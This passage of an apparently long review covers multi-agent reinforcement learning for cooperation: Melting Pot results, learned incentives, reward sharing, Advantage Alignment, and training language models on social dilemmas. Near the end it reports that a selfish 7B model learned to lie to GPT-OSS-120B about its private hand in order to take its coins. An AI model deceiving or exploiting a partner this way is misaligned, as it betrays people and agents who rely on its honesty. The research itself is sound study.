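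| Clean Up, average of six tests with strangers | 41 / 166 | 110 / 208 | 142 / 133 |

Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that agents with a collective reward learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. They also note that shared rewards are known to make credit assignment harder and can produce lazy agents.

Exploitation could explain some of these results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a collective reward earned about 20 among themselves but only about 6 when two defectors joined them. However, they also earned about 6 when they joined unconditional cooperators, who do not exploit anyone. The collective-reward agents probably relied on routines that only their training partners shared.

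Results were similar in a version of Harvest in which two agents have to guard a room together. V-MPO agents with a collective reward earned 45 each when playing with each other and 50 when two aggressive intruders joined them. They earned only 5 when they visited a population of good partners.

In Clean Up, only agents trained on collective reward learned to do significantly better than random play. The V-MPO agents among them earned 189 each when they played together but only 13.5 when every player was a copy of one agent, so their success depended on a division of labour.

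In the open version of Harvest, agents with a collective reward earned 51 to 66 each when playing together. Selfish agents earned 16, less than agents moving at random. With strangers, each type of agent did better in one of the two tests. When the apples were in rooms that a single agent could guard, selfish agents did better in every comparison. An agent that can keep others out has a selfish reason to leave some apples to regrow.

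#### What the score leaves out

The main score excludes benefits to the strangers. An agent that joins seven strangers and cleans their river may raise the group's total while scoring badly itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured the strangers' returns when the tested agents were not the majority.

On average, strangers earned more alongside agents trained on collective reward, except in the cooking and chemistry games where those agents had not learned the task. In Chicken, the strangers' returns rose sharply but became slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger found a cooperative agent to exploit. Agents with a low Melting Pot score can therefore be good partners, and a designer who wants agents to help others needs to record the returns of both the agents and their partners.

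### Later Melting Pot results

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 games, over 250 tests and three training runs per game. Agents with a collective reward still did worse overall. They did best in Clean Up, as before, and now also in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Harvest.

The researchers had added many tests, retuned the algorithms and given two of them a component that rescales rewards of very different sizes. Any of these changes could explain why the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt reversed. The 2021 scores are therefore weak evidence that collective reward is worse in any particular game.

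Rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, acting at random scores so low that every trained agent appeared to do well, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

#### The contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in 2023 in which people optimised for the main score. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used four games and 51 unseen tests. Eight teams beat the best earlier results.

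The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. The rules included ways to recognise which players were the team's own agents. The team had the highest average score but was among the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Teams that earned high returns often left the strangers with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one episode of a game about claiming territory, two agents from the same team removed the only stranger and then divided the land between them. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank teams on each game separately and use several measures of welfare.

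In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used labels for the skills each test required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, to estimate how well each entry did with and without each requirement. The top entries stood out mainly on tests that did not require these skills. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are imprecise because few tests required some of the skills, but they fit the evidence that a high score didn't always come from cooperation.

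#### Newer tests

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine Melting Pot games so that agents train at least 50 times faster. They then mixed agents trained on collective reward with selfish agents trained separately. This tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but does not use Melting Pot's bots.

In open Harvest, a single selfish agent could cause severe losses for the others because it ate the last apple in each patch. The cooperative agents had learned to leave many apples uneaten, so they held back while the selfish agent stripped the field. When the apples were divided between two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do similar damage, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and a selfish agent did better than the cleaners once enough agents were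 cleaning.

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a successor contest in which agents interacted with varied partners in situations described in text and had to find opportunities for mutual gain.

*OpenSocialJax* also changes the rules and hides how tools, rewards and regrowth work, so models have to discover the rules while adapting to their co-players over repeated trials. They discovered many of the rules, but every team eventually exhausted the shared resource in the Harvest variant. Models could fail there because they misunderstand either the game or the other players, whereas Melting Pot is designed to isolate the second problem by keeping the game familiar.

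### Training with varied partners

If agents fail with strangers because their training partners were too similar, more varied partners may help. Madhushani and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using social value orientation (SVO) to vary the partners. They trained four bots, with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, that ranged from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. They then froze the bots and trained a new agent to play against them.

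The new agent was always selfish, and so was the comparison agent, which trained against selfish bots that all behaved much alike. The experiment therefore tests whether varied partners help a selfish learner, not whether the learner benefits from caring about others.

In the two-player games, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one agent fires a beam at the other, both receive rewards that depend on the tokens they hold. Madhushani and colleagues used these payoffs:

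| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

They then tested the learners in each game with ten kinds of unfamiliar partner from Melting Pot 2.0. The next table gives the rescaled scores. It also includes a five-player game, Externality Mushrooms, and learners that trained against both the final bots and earlier, less skilled versions of them.

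| Training partners | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied SVO bots | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Varied SVO bots and earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish bots and earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |

In the Stag Hunt, the best choice is to do the same as the partner. Selfish bots always hunted hare, so a learner trained with them did too. The learner trained with varied bots met both cooperative and uncooperative partners, and learned to cooperate mainly with the cooperative ones. This raised its score by only 0.02.

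In Chicken, the best choice is to do the opposite of what the partner does. The learner trained with varied bots learned to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, so its flexibility let it exploit cooperative partners. It still scored lower than the learner trained with selfish bots. Many test partners defected more than half the time but not always, and the learner trained with varied bots did not cooperate with them often enough.

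In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings more reward than cooperating in each encounter, whatever the partner does. The bots differed in how often they cooperated, but none changed its behaviour in response to the learner. Cooperating therefore never brought the learner any later reward, and the learner came to defect against every bot.

Always defecting works badly against some of the test partners. One plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds with this partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 30, while one that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. To learn that cooperating earns more, an agent needs training partners that retaliate.

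Both learners always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they should have had similar scores, but one scored 0.738 and the other 0.777. Madhushani and colleagues did not explain this gap. It could be due to chance, because each result averages only three training runs.

In Externality Mushrooms, the learner's exposure to unskilled partners mattered more than variety in its partners' preferences. A useful training group may therefore need partners with a range of skill levels and preferences, including some that retaliate.

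### Human partners

People also decide whether to keep playing with an agent. For *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske recruited 501 people to play Coins with learning agents. Players gained 1 point for each coin they collected, and if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2 points.

The four agents had an SVO of either 0° or 45°. Two of them acted at random half the time, which made them clumsy. In the first two studies, 200 people each played 12 one-minute games with the agents and were paid for their points. The second study raised all the rewards by 2 so that nobody could lose points.

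People rated the 45° agents as much warmer than selfish ones and preferred them. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one, probably because it took fewer of their coins. In both studies, among agents that seemed equally warm, people tended to like the more competent ones less.

In the third study, 301 people played a game with one agent, then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. Those who had rated the agent as warmer were more likely to play with it again. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the points people had earned with the agent.

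Some participants noticed that the 45° agents were easy to exploit. One admitted stealing coins and feeling bad about it, while another tried not to take many points from an agent that seemed too nice. McKee, Bai and Fiske contrast this guilt with earlier research that found that people were keen to exploit benevolent AI. Guilt may protect agents to some extent in a one-minute game, but it is a poor safeguard when more is at stake or when the partner is another program.

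### A test procedure

1. **Start with familiar partners.** Record how the agents do with their training partners, then with copies of each agent. If the score falls sharply with copies, the group probably depends on specialists.
2. **Add strangers with known behaviour.** Include partners that always cooperate, always defect, reciprocate, and reciprocate with occasional mistakes. Melting Pot 2.0 also has one that starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat if the other player defects.
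3. **Add less predictable strangers.** Use separately trained agents with different preferences and levels of skill.
4. **Change the numbers.** Test one agent among many strangers, an even mix, and one stranger among many tested agents.
5. **Keep some partners back.** Use one set while improving the agents and a clearly different set for the final result. Trivedi and colleagues suspected that their final tests were too similar to the practice ones.
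6. **Include people if the agents will work with them.** Record their returns and their ratings, and let them choose whether to continue.

Evaluators should record the average and lowest returns of both the tested agents and the strangers for each game and type of partner. They should measure returns in environment reward and report the original numbers next to any rescaled scores. Repeating the test with selfish agents in place of the tested agents then shows who gains or loses from the social preference.

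Measuring behaviour directly also helps, for example by counting how much waste each agent cleans. Such counts need checking against returns. Guo and colleagues used the number of uneaten apples as a sign of restraint in Harvest, but some very altruistic agents left apples that no other agent collected.

#### Telling cooperation from exploitability

To tell whether an agent cooperates safely, we need to measure returns with several kinds of partner. The table shows returns over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the tested agent's return first and its partner's second. In each round, both players receive 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0.

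| Tested agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 / 30 | 0 / 50 | 30 / 30 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 / 30 | 9 / 14 | 30 / 30 |
| Always defects | 50 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 14 / 9 |

The first two agents, an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat, behave identically until a partner defects. A partner can exploit the unconditional cooperator by defecting, which raises the partner's return from 30 to 50. Defecting against tit-for-tat lowers the partner's return from 30 to 14.

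The tested agent's own return is not enough to identify the best partner. The unconditional cooperator's return totals 60 across the three tests, compared with 69 for tit-for-tat and 74 for the defector. Adding a second tit-for-tat partner to the test changes these totals to 90, 99 and 88, which moves the defector from first place to last. An average score depends heavily on which partners the designer includes.

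Low returns can have different causes. If the tested agent earns little while its partner earns more than mutual cooperation would yield, the partner is exploiting it. If both earn little, they may be failing to coordinate, or the tested agent may be protecting itself from a defector. Testing the same agent with a reliable cooperator helps to distinguish these cases.

Tests with fixed partners may miss a weakness that a learning opponent would find. As a final check, the designer can freeze the tested agents and train a selfish newcomer against them. If the newcomer earns the most by cooperating, the agents' behaviour makes cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish partner. The agents are exploitable if the newcomer earns more by free-riding while their returns fall, even if they did well in the earlier tests.

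## Getting cooperation while rewards stay self-interested

Selfish newcomers can exploit agents that are unconditionally kind, so a designer may prefer to let each agent keep maximising its own reward but change which actions bring that reward. Agents can reward one another for cooperating, commit in advance to share their rewards, or learn to treat others as others have treated them.

### Gifts of reward

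The simplest way to let agents reward one another is to give them a "gift" action. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added one to a Harvest game with ten selfish agents. Each gift was worth a total reward of 1, split equally among all the agents within range. The agents could also use a beam to remove one another from play temporarily.

One rule makes the giver lose whatever it gives. Two others draw gifts from a separate budget, which is either 40 per episode or grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects. With either budget, the harvest collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as it did without gifts. When givers lost what they gave, the agents avoided the collapse and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

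The harvest probably kept going mainly because agents removed rivals by shooting them, rather than because they paid each other for restraint. Agents act at random early in training, so they often gave by accident and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to shoot their neighbours to avoid this loss, and were therefore already good at shooting when apples became scarce.

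The gifts may also have encouraged some restraint, because these agents were slower to become greedy even when the researchers disabled both the gifts and the beam. But by the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving. An agent does better by accepting gifts and giving none, and since all the agents looked alike, none could withhold gifts from those that never gave back.

### Learned incentives

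Ordinary learners also struggle to discover that rewarding other agents can be worthwhile. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, often several episodes later, but the giver's learning algorithm credits an action only with rewards the giver receives in the same episode. Yang and colleagues, who designed Escape Room, addressed this in 2020 with Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

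A LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which takes the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs a payment for each of them. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each updates its policy using its environment reward plus the payments it received.
2. They play another episode with their new policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment return in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

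The third step is to work out how giving the recipient a slightly larger reward would have changed its update, and how that change would have affected the giver's return.

In Escape Room, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave and earn 10. If the agent that leaves gives 1.5 points to the one that pulls the lever, they end up with 8.5 and 0.5, so both gain. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) agents came close to the highest possible total of 9, and groups of three, where two must pull, came close to their maximum of 8. Giving ordinary selfish learners a plain gift action helped in some runs and failed in others.

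In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more apples than inequity-averse agents and nearly as many as agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

The basic method requires knowledge of the other agents' policies and how they learn. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the policies from observed actions. This version solved Escape Room more slowly and still needed the other agents' observations and rewards.

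#### How payments can lead to exploitation

Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner −3. The LIO agent defected while paying its partner to cooperate. A payment just over 1 makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, but leaves the cooperator barely better off than under mutual defection.

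An agent may also stop giving incentives once the recipient has formed a habit. In the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) reduced the reward for leaving Escape Room to 1.1. Ordinary learners then stayed where they were and got 0. With LIO, one agent kept pulling the lever at a loss after the incentives had stopped, while the other left through the door. Letting agents reject incentives ended both the exploitation and the cooperation.

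In Chelărescu's Clean Up experiment, the agent that paid the cleaner lost out. It finished with −60 and the cleaner with 100, whereas independent learners got 5 each. When the payer tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

#### Payments that adjust to the rewards

An incentive that works in one game may be the wrong size if the game's rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma but stopped when the researchers rescaled its payoffs. A weighted sum of rewards doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged.

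Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, adjusts agents' rewards according to the differences between them. An agent that does at least as well as it predicted reports its reward to its neighbours, and each neighbour compares that reward with its own recent average. If a defector gets 5 and its victim has been averaging 0, the defector loses 5 and the victim gains 5. This effectively swaps their rewards, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. But every agent has to report its reward honestly and accept the deduction, because a selfish newcomer that ignores the arrangement can defect and keep its 5.

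### Committing to share rewards

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* proposes a binding agreement made before the game. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its future reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

This is the same formula as a social term with α = 1 − s, so the threshold for cooperation is also the same. Here, however, the reward actually changes hands, so the agents can still care only about what they themselves receive. They also have a selfish reason to sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, two agents that each give away slightly more than 40% of their reward will both cooperate and end up with 3 each instead of 1.

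A promise to share reward makes the other agents more cooperative, unlike a social term, which makes the agent that has it more cooperative. Suppose only one of the two players promises to give away 30% of its reward. That player still does best by defecting. Its partner now gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates. The player that made the promise keeps 3.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the outcome is as unequal as the one between the LIO agent and the ordinary learner.

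The share of their rewards that agents have to give away depends on whose rewards each agent's actions affect. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the others 3 in total by cooperating. If the benefit is spread evenly over the whole group, agents can keep up to 60% of their rewards in a group of three but only 25% in a group of ten. If the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next agent, they can keep up to 75% in a group of any size, as long as each agent shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it.

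These agreements require enforcement and a currency that all agents value equally. Some agents may refuse to sign. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to swerve gains nothing by offering a share. Finding the best set of transfers requires knowing everyone's payoffs, and the computing time roughly triples with each extra player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop. People outside the agreement can lose from it, as they do when firms collude.

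### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping needs neither payments nor contracts. An agent chooses its ordinary actions partly for their effect on what its co-players learn. The first such method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. Instead of maximising its return against the co-player's current policy θ₂, a LOLA agent with policy θ₁ maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is the agent's expected return and Δθ₂ is the co-player's next learning step. That step depends on how the agent behaves, so the agent can influence it. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method requires the co-player's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule.

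#### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Ordinary policy gradient methods reinforce an action in proportion to its advantage for the agent, A₁ᵗ, which is how far it beat the critic's prediction. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁ᵗ + βγ × ( Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁ᵏ ) × A₂ᵗ

where A₂ᵗ is the co-player's advantage at the same step and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets records whether the agent's recent results were better or worse than expected. The added term therefore reinforces an action that benefits the co-player if the agent's recent results were good, and discourages it if they were bad. For an action that harms the co-player, the effects are reversed.

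An agent's responses change what its co-player learns. If the co-player cooperates and the agent helps it in the next round, the co-player's learning algorithm credits some of the resulting reward to the earlier cooperation, so the co-player becomes more likely to cooperate again. If the agent responds to defection by harming the co-player, defecting becomes less rewarding.

A social term gives the co-player's advantage a fixed positive weight, whereas in Advantage Alignment the weight can become negative. Suppose helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the co-player. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the signals for helping are:

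| Agent's result in the previous round | Equal weight on both agents | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 better than expected | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 0.45 × 1.8 × 3 = 1.43 |
| 2 worse than expected | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 0.45 × 1.8 × 3 = −3.43 |

The agent with equal weights learns to help in both cases, which is unconditional kindness. The other agent learns to help only after it has been doing well, which is reciprocity.

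Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Unlike a social term, it can't stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium, but it can steer learners towards a cooperative equilibrium.

#### Results against selfish partners

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment behaved much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also used a negotiation game in which two agents repeatedly divide items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Selfish PPO agents claimed as much of every item as they could and did badly together. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate, so selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another, and an agent that always claimed everything could not exploit them.

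Advantage Alignment also did well in the open version of Harvest from Melting Pot 2.0, where five copies of an agent play with two unfamiliar, selfish agents. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on Melting Pot's rescaled score, where the exploiter gets 1. No other method scored above 0.94.

However, the winning agents guarded their own bushes, shot intruders and ate with only moderate restraint. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At β = 2, agents left some apples on every bush and achieved the highest group return of the three settings, but greedy strangers exploited them. The strength of reciprocity therefore needs as much tuning as the weight in a social term.

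*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later used Advantage Alignment to train language models. Shaping can also help when agents share an interest but fail to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt experiments in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), both agents ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs without shaping, and shaping helped overcome this failure.

#### Shaping with less information

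Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training to estimate the co-player's advantages. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DUOS, a method that instead trains a network on many simulated opponents to serve as the agent's learning rule. When the agent later meets a real opponent, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the opponent's visible actions. In tournaments across five games, DUOS had the highest average score and also did best when playing against copies of itself.

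DUOS still relies partly on a shared reward. When Lee and colleagues trained the rule against copies of itself, they credited each copy with the average of the two returns, which is equivalent to α = 0.5. They also note that opponent shaping can be used to exploit others.

### How the alternatives compare with a social term

| Method | What it must know about others | How many must adopt it | Resistance to exploitation | Main costs |
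|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social term | Their rewards, or estimates of them | One in some games, most of the group in others | Weak if the weight is fixed | Reward given up to help others |
| Gifts | Who is within range | Any agent can give, but lasting exchange needs several | Weak, since others can accept gifts and give none | The gifts |
| LIO | Their actions, observations, rewards and way of learning | One payer, if the others learn from payments | The payer can exploit others, or pay too much | Payments and extra computation |
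| Reward transfer | Everyone's payoffs, to calculate the shares | Usually everyone | Strong if the agreement is enforced | Enforcement and the shares given away |
| Advantage Alignment | Their rewards during training | One, if the co-players also learn | Good at some values of β | A second critic and careful tuning |

When one designer controls all the agents, adding a social term to the reward takes only a small change to ordinary training and no model of how the other agents learn. The term can also make an agent help someone who can never return the favour, such as the next cook in a shared kitchen, whereas reciprocity gives it no reason to do so.

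Reciprocity can also prolong a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Each then earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

The case for self-interested rewards is strongest when the agents belong to different owners. An owner has little reason to give its agent a preference that lowers the agent's reward, but may accept a contract or a reciprocal policy that raises it. If the owners can enforce an agreement, sharing rewards can make cooperation the best choice for everyone who signs. Without enforcement, reciprocity still gives a selfish co-player a reason to cooperate if the agents meet repeatedly and can recognise one another.

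## Training language models to weigh others' payoffs

Grid-world agents begin by acting at random, so any cooperation they show comes from training in the game. Language models have already learned from human writing, and most have had further training to be helpful. They therefore start with habits, some of them cooperative, which a reward can strengthen or erase.

### How models play before training on a game

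*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier study. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves before the other, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when moving first, compared with 30% for people. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, but GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs.

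Lu and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt weights to these choices. GPT-4o's guilt weight was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy weight was 0.04, compared with 0.16. Its guilt weight is above the threshold of 0.4 for cooperating with a cooperator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. The weights only summarise behaviour, and they don't capture the fact that GPT-4o almost never cooperated with a player who had already defected.

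By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which specialise in reasoning about mathematics and code, almost never cooperated in the same games, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which cooperation changes. They compared three released versions of each of seven families of small open models: a base model trained to predict text, a version also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven kinds of dilemma.

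In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where helping the others lowers a player's own payoff, base models cooperated about 54% of the time when they could see the last 40 rounds. Versions with supervised fine-tuning cooperated 14% of the time and the final versions 10%. Across six games, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 11 points in the final versions, but by only about 1 point in base models.

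Part of this decline may reflect better understanding. Base models cooperated about 54% of the time in that game whatever the payoffs were, which is close to random choice between two actions. Chance can't explain everything, though. In a game where one volunteer was enough for the whole group, base models volunteered about 76% of the time and the final versions only about 40%. Most of the average change in the effect of memory was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the preference and reward training. The developers had not trained any of these models on the games' payoffs, so the comparison doesn't show how rewarding models for those payoffs would change their behaviour.

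### What individual reward does to cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested that directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first published in November 2025. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0, as before. The instructions call the actions A and B and never name the game, so a model can't simply recall advice about it.
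- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without exchanging messages. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents can see all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values the coins more, so the agents have to exchange messages to find out.

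In the two dividing games, both agents submit claims for how much to keep. If the claims add up to more than the amount available, each agent receives a share in proportion to its claim.

If both agents in Trust-and-Split claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, for an average payoff of 27.5. If the agent that values coins less leaves them all to the other, the payoffs are 100 and 0, for an average of 50. Over several rounds both agents do better this way, as long as each trusts the other to do the same when the roles change.

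The researchers trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used a version of GRPO, which compares each game's return with those from other games with the same starting conditions. When each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff, every model learned to play greedily in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training. In the dividing games, the Qwen models briefly found more profitable splits before their agreements collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Being able to talk did not prevent this. In Trust-and-Split, agents honestly told each other which hand they had but still claimed all the coins.

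#### Paying each agent the sum of both rewards

Piche and colleagues then changed the reward to the sum of both agents' payoffs, which is equivalent to α = 0.5. They report results for this reward only in Trust-and-Split, where the agents averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50 as long as both had it.

A third set of agents learned with Advantage Alignment, which rewards helping a co-player after good results and discourages it after bad ones. The table compares the three kinds of agent by average payoff per round. The cooperators in the first two games are fixed programs, while those in Trust-and-Split learned from the summed reward. Some entries for the Prisoner's Dilemma follow directly from its payoffs.

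| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 1 / 1 | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 3 / 3 | about 128 / 128 | 49.9 / 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 0 / 5 | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | about 3 / 3 | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | about 0.9 / 1.4 | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
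| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | about 3 / 3 | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

An agent trained on the summed reward got 17.5 against a greedy partner, less than the 27.5 it would have got by being greedy too. Its partner got slightly more than it would have under full cooperation. Language models therefore show the same weakness as the small networks in earlier experiments.

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners. They also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm. When paired with each other, they reached only 83% of the possible payoff in Trust-and-Split, mainly because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

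When β, the strength of the reciprocal part, was too small, models became greedy again. When it was too large, models could increase their training signal by doing worse than expected themselves, because multiplying two negative results gives a positive one. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became garbled in all three runs, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

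A simpler alternative to training is to tell the model to play tit-for-tat. This produced reciprocal behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not robust cooperation in the dividing games, where cooperating requires judging who values what as well as copying the other player's last move.

#### Training a newcomer to exploit a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they set to reason only a little before each answer. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, then asked GPT-OSS-120B to take fewer, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

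The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano, though only in a single run. When the newcomer trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent instead, it learned to cooperate, because playing greedily earned it lower rewards.

General training left GPT-OSS-120B cooperative enough for a smaller model to exploit, at least at low reasoning effort. To avoid this, it needed to check its partner's claims and stop cooperating after a lie. More concern for others would not have helped.

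### When a model bargains for someone else

A model that acts for a user can also give away too much. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small language model often treated any agreement as a success and conceded too easily. In job negotiations, the model acting for the worker secured the worker's preferred workplace in 39% of agreements before training and 68% to 72% afterwards. The trained model protected the terms its user valued most and bargained over salary and holiday.

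In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers rewarded a model with 30 billion parameters for the surplus it won in two-party bargaining. In held-out tests, it won more than twice as much surplus as leading models such as GPT-5.4.

Such gains don't necessarily lower the total payoff, as greed does in a social dilemma. When a buyer and seller haggle over a price, whatever one gains the other loses, so the total stays the same. In a job negotiation, both sides may gain if each concedes what it values less. But a reward that counts only one side's surplus encourages the model to look for such deals only when they benefit its own user.

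Reinforcement learning also seems to teach models the social skills that a reward measures. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) finds that trained agents became especially good at inferring roles and predicting others' decisions in hidden-role games such as Avalon, where players try to work out who is secretly working against the group. The agents learned to sway others' votes when the reward explicitly covered that influence. A designer who wants a model to look after its co-player's interests may likewise have to include those interests in the reward.

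### Team rewards for language models

Developers already train groups of language models on shared rewards, mostly for tasks where all the agents have the same goal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every agent learns from one collective reward, without any estimate of each agent's contribution. The agents learn their roles and hierarchy rather than having the designer assign them.

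This is a team problem, like OpenAI Five's, because no agent gains when the group fails. *Avalon-M1* also notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned from its team's outcome, a collaboration bonus and a delay penalty. In the OpenCleanup tests, the same model cleaned less in later trials and got lower returns. Those tests didn't isolate the effect of the bonus, but they give reason to doubt that learning to collaborate on a shared task is enough when each agent can gain by leaving the work to others.

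### Rewards for moral choices

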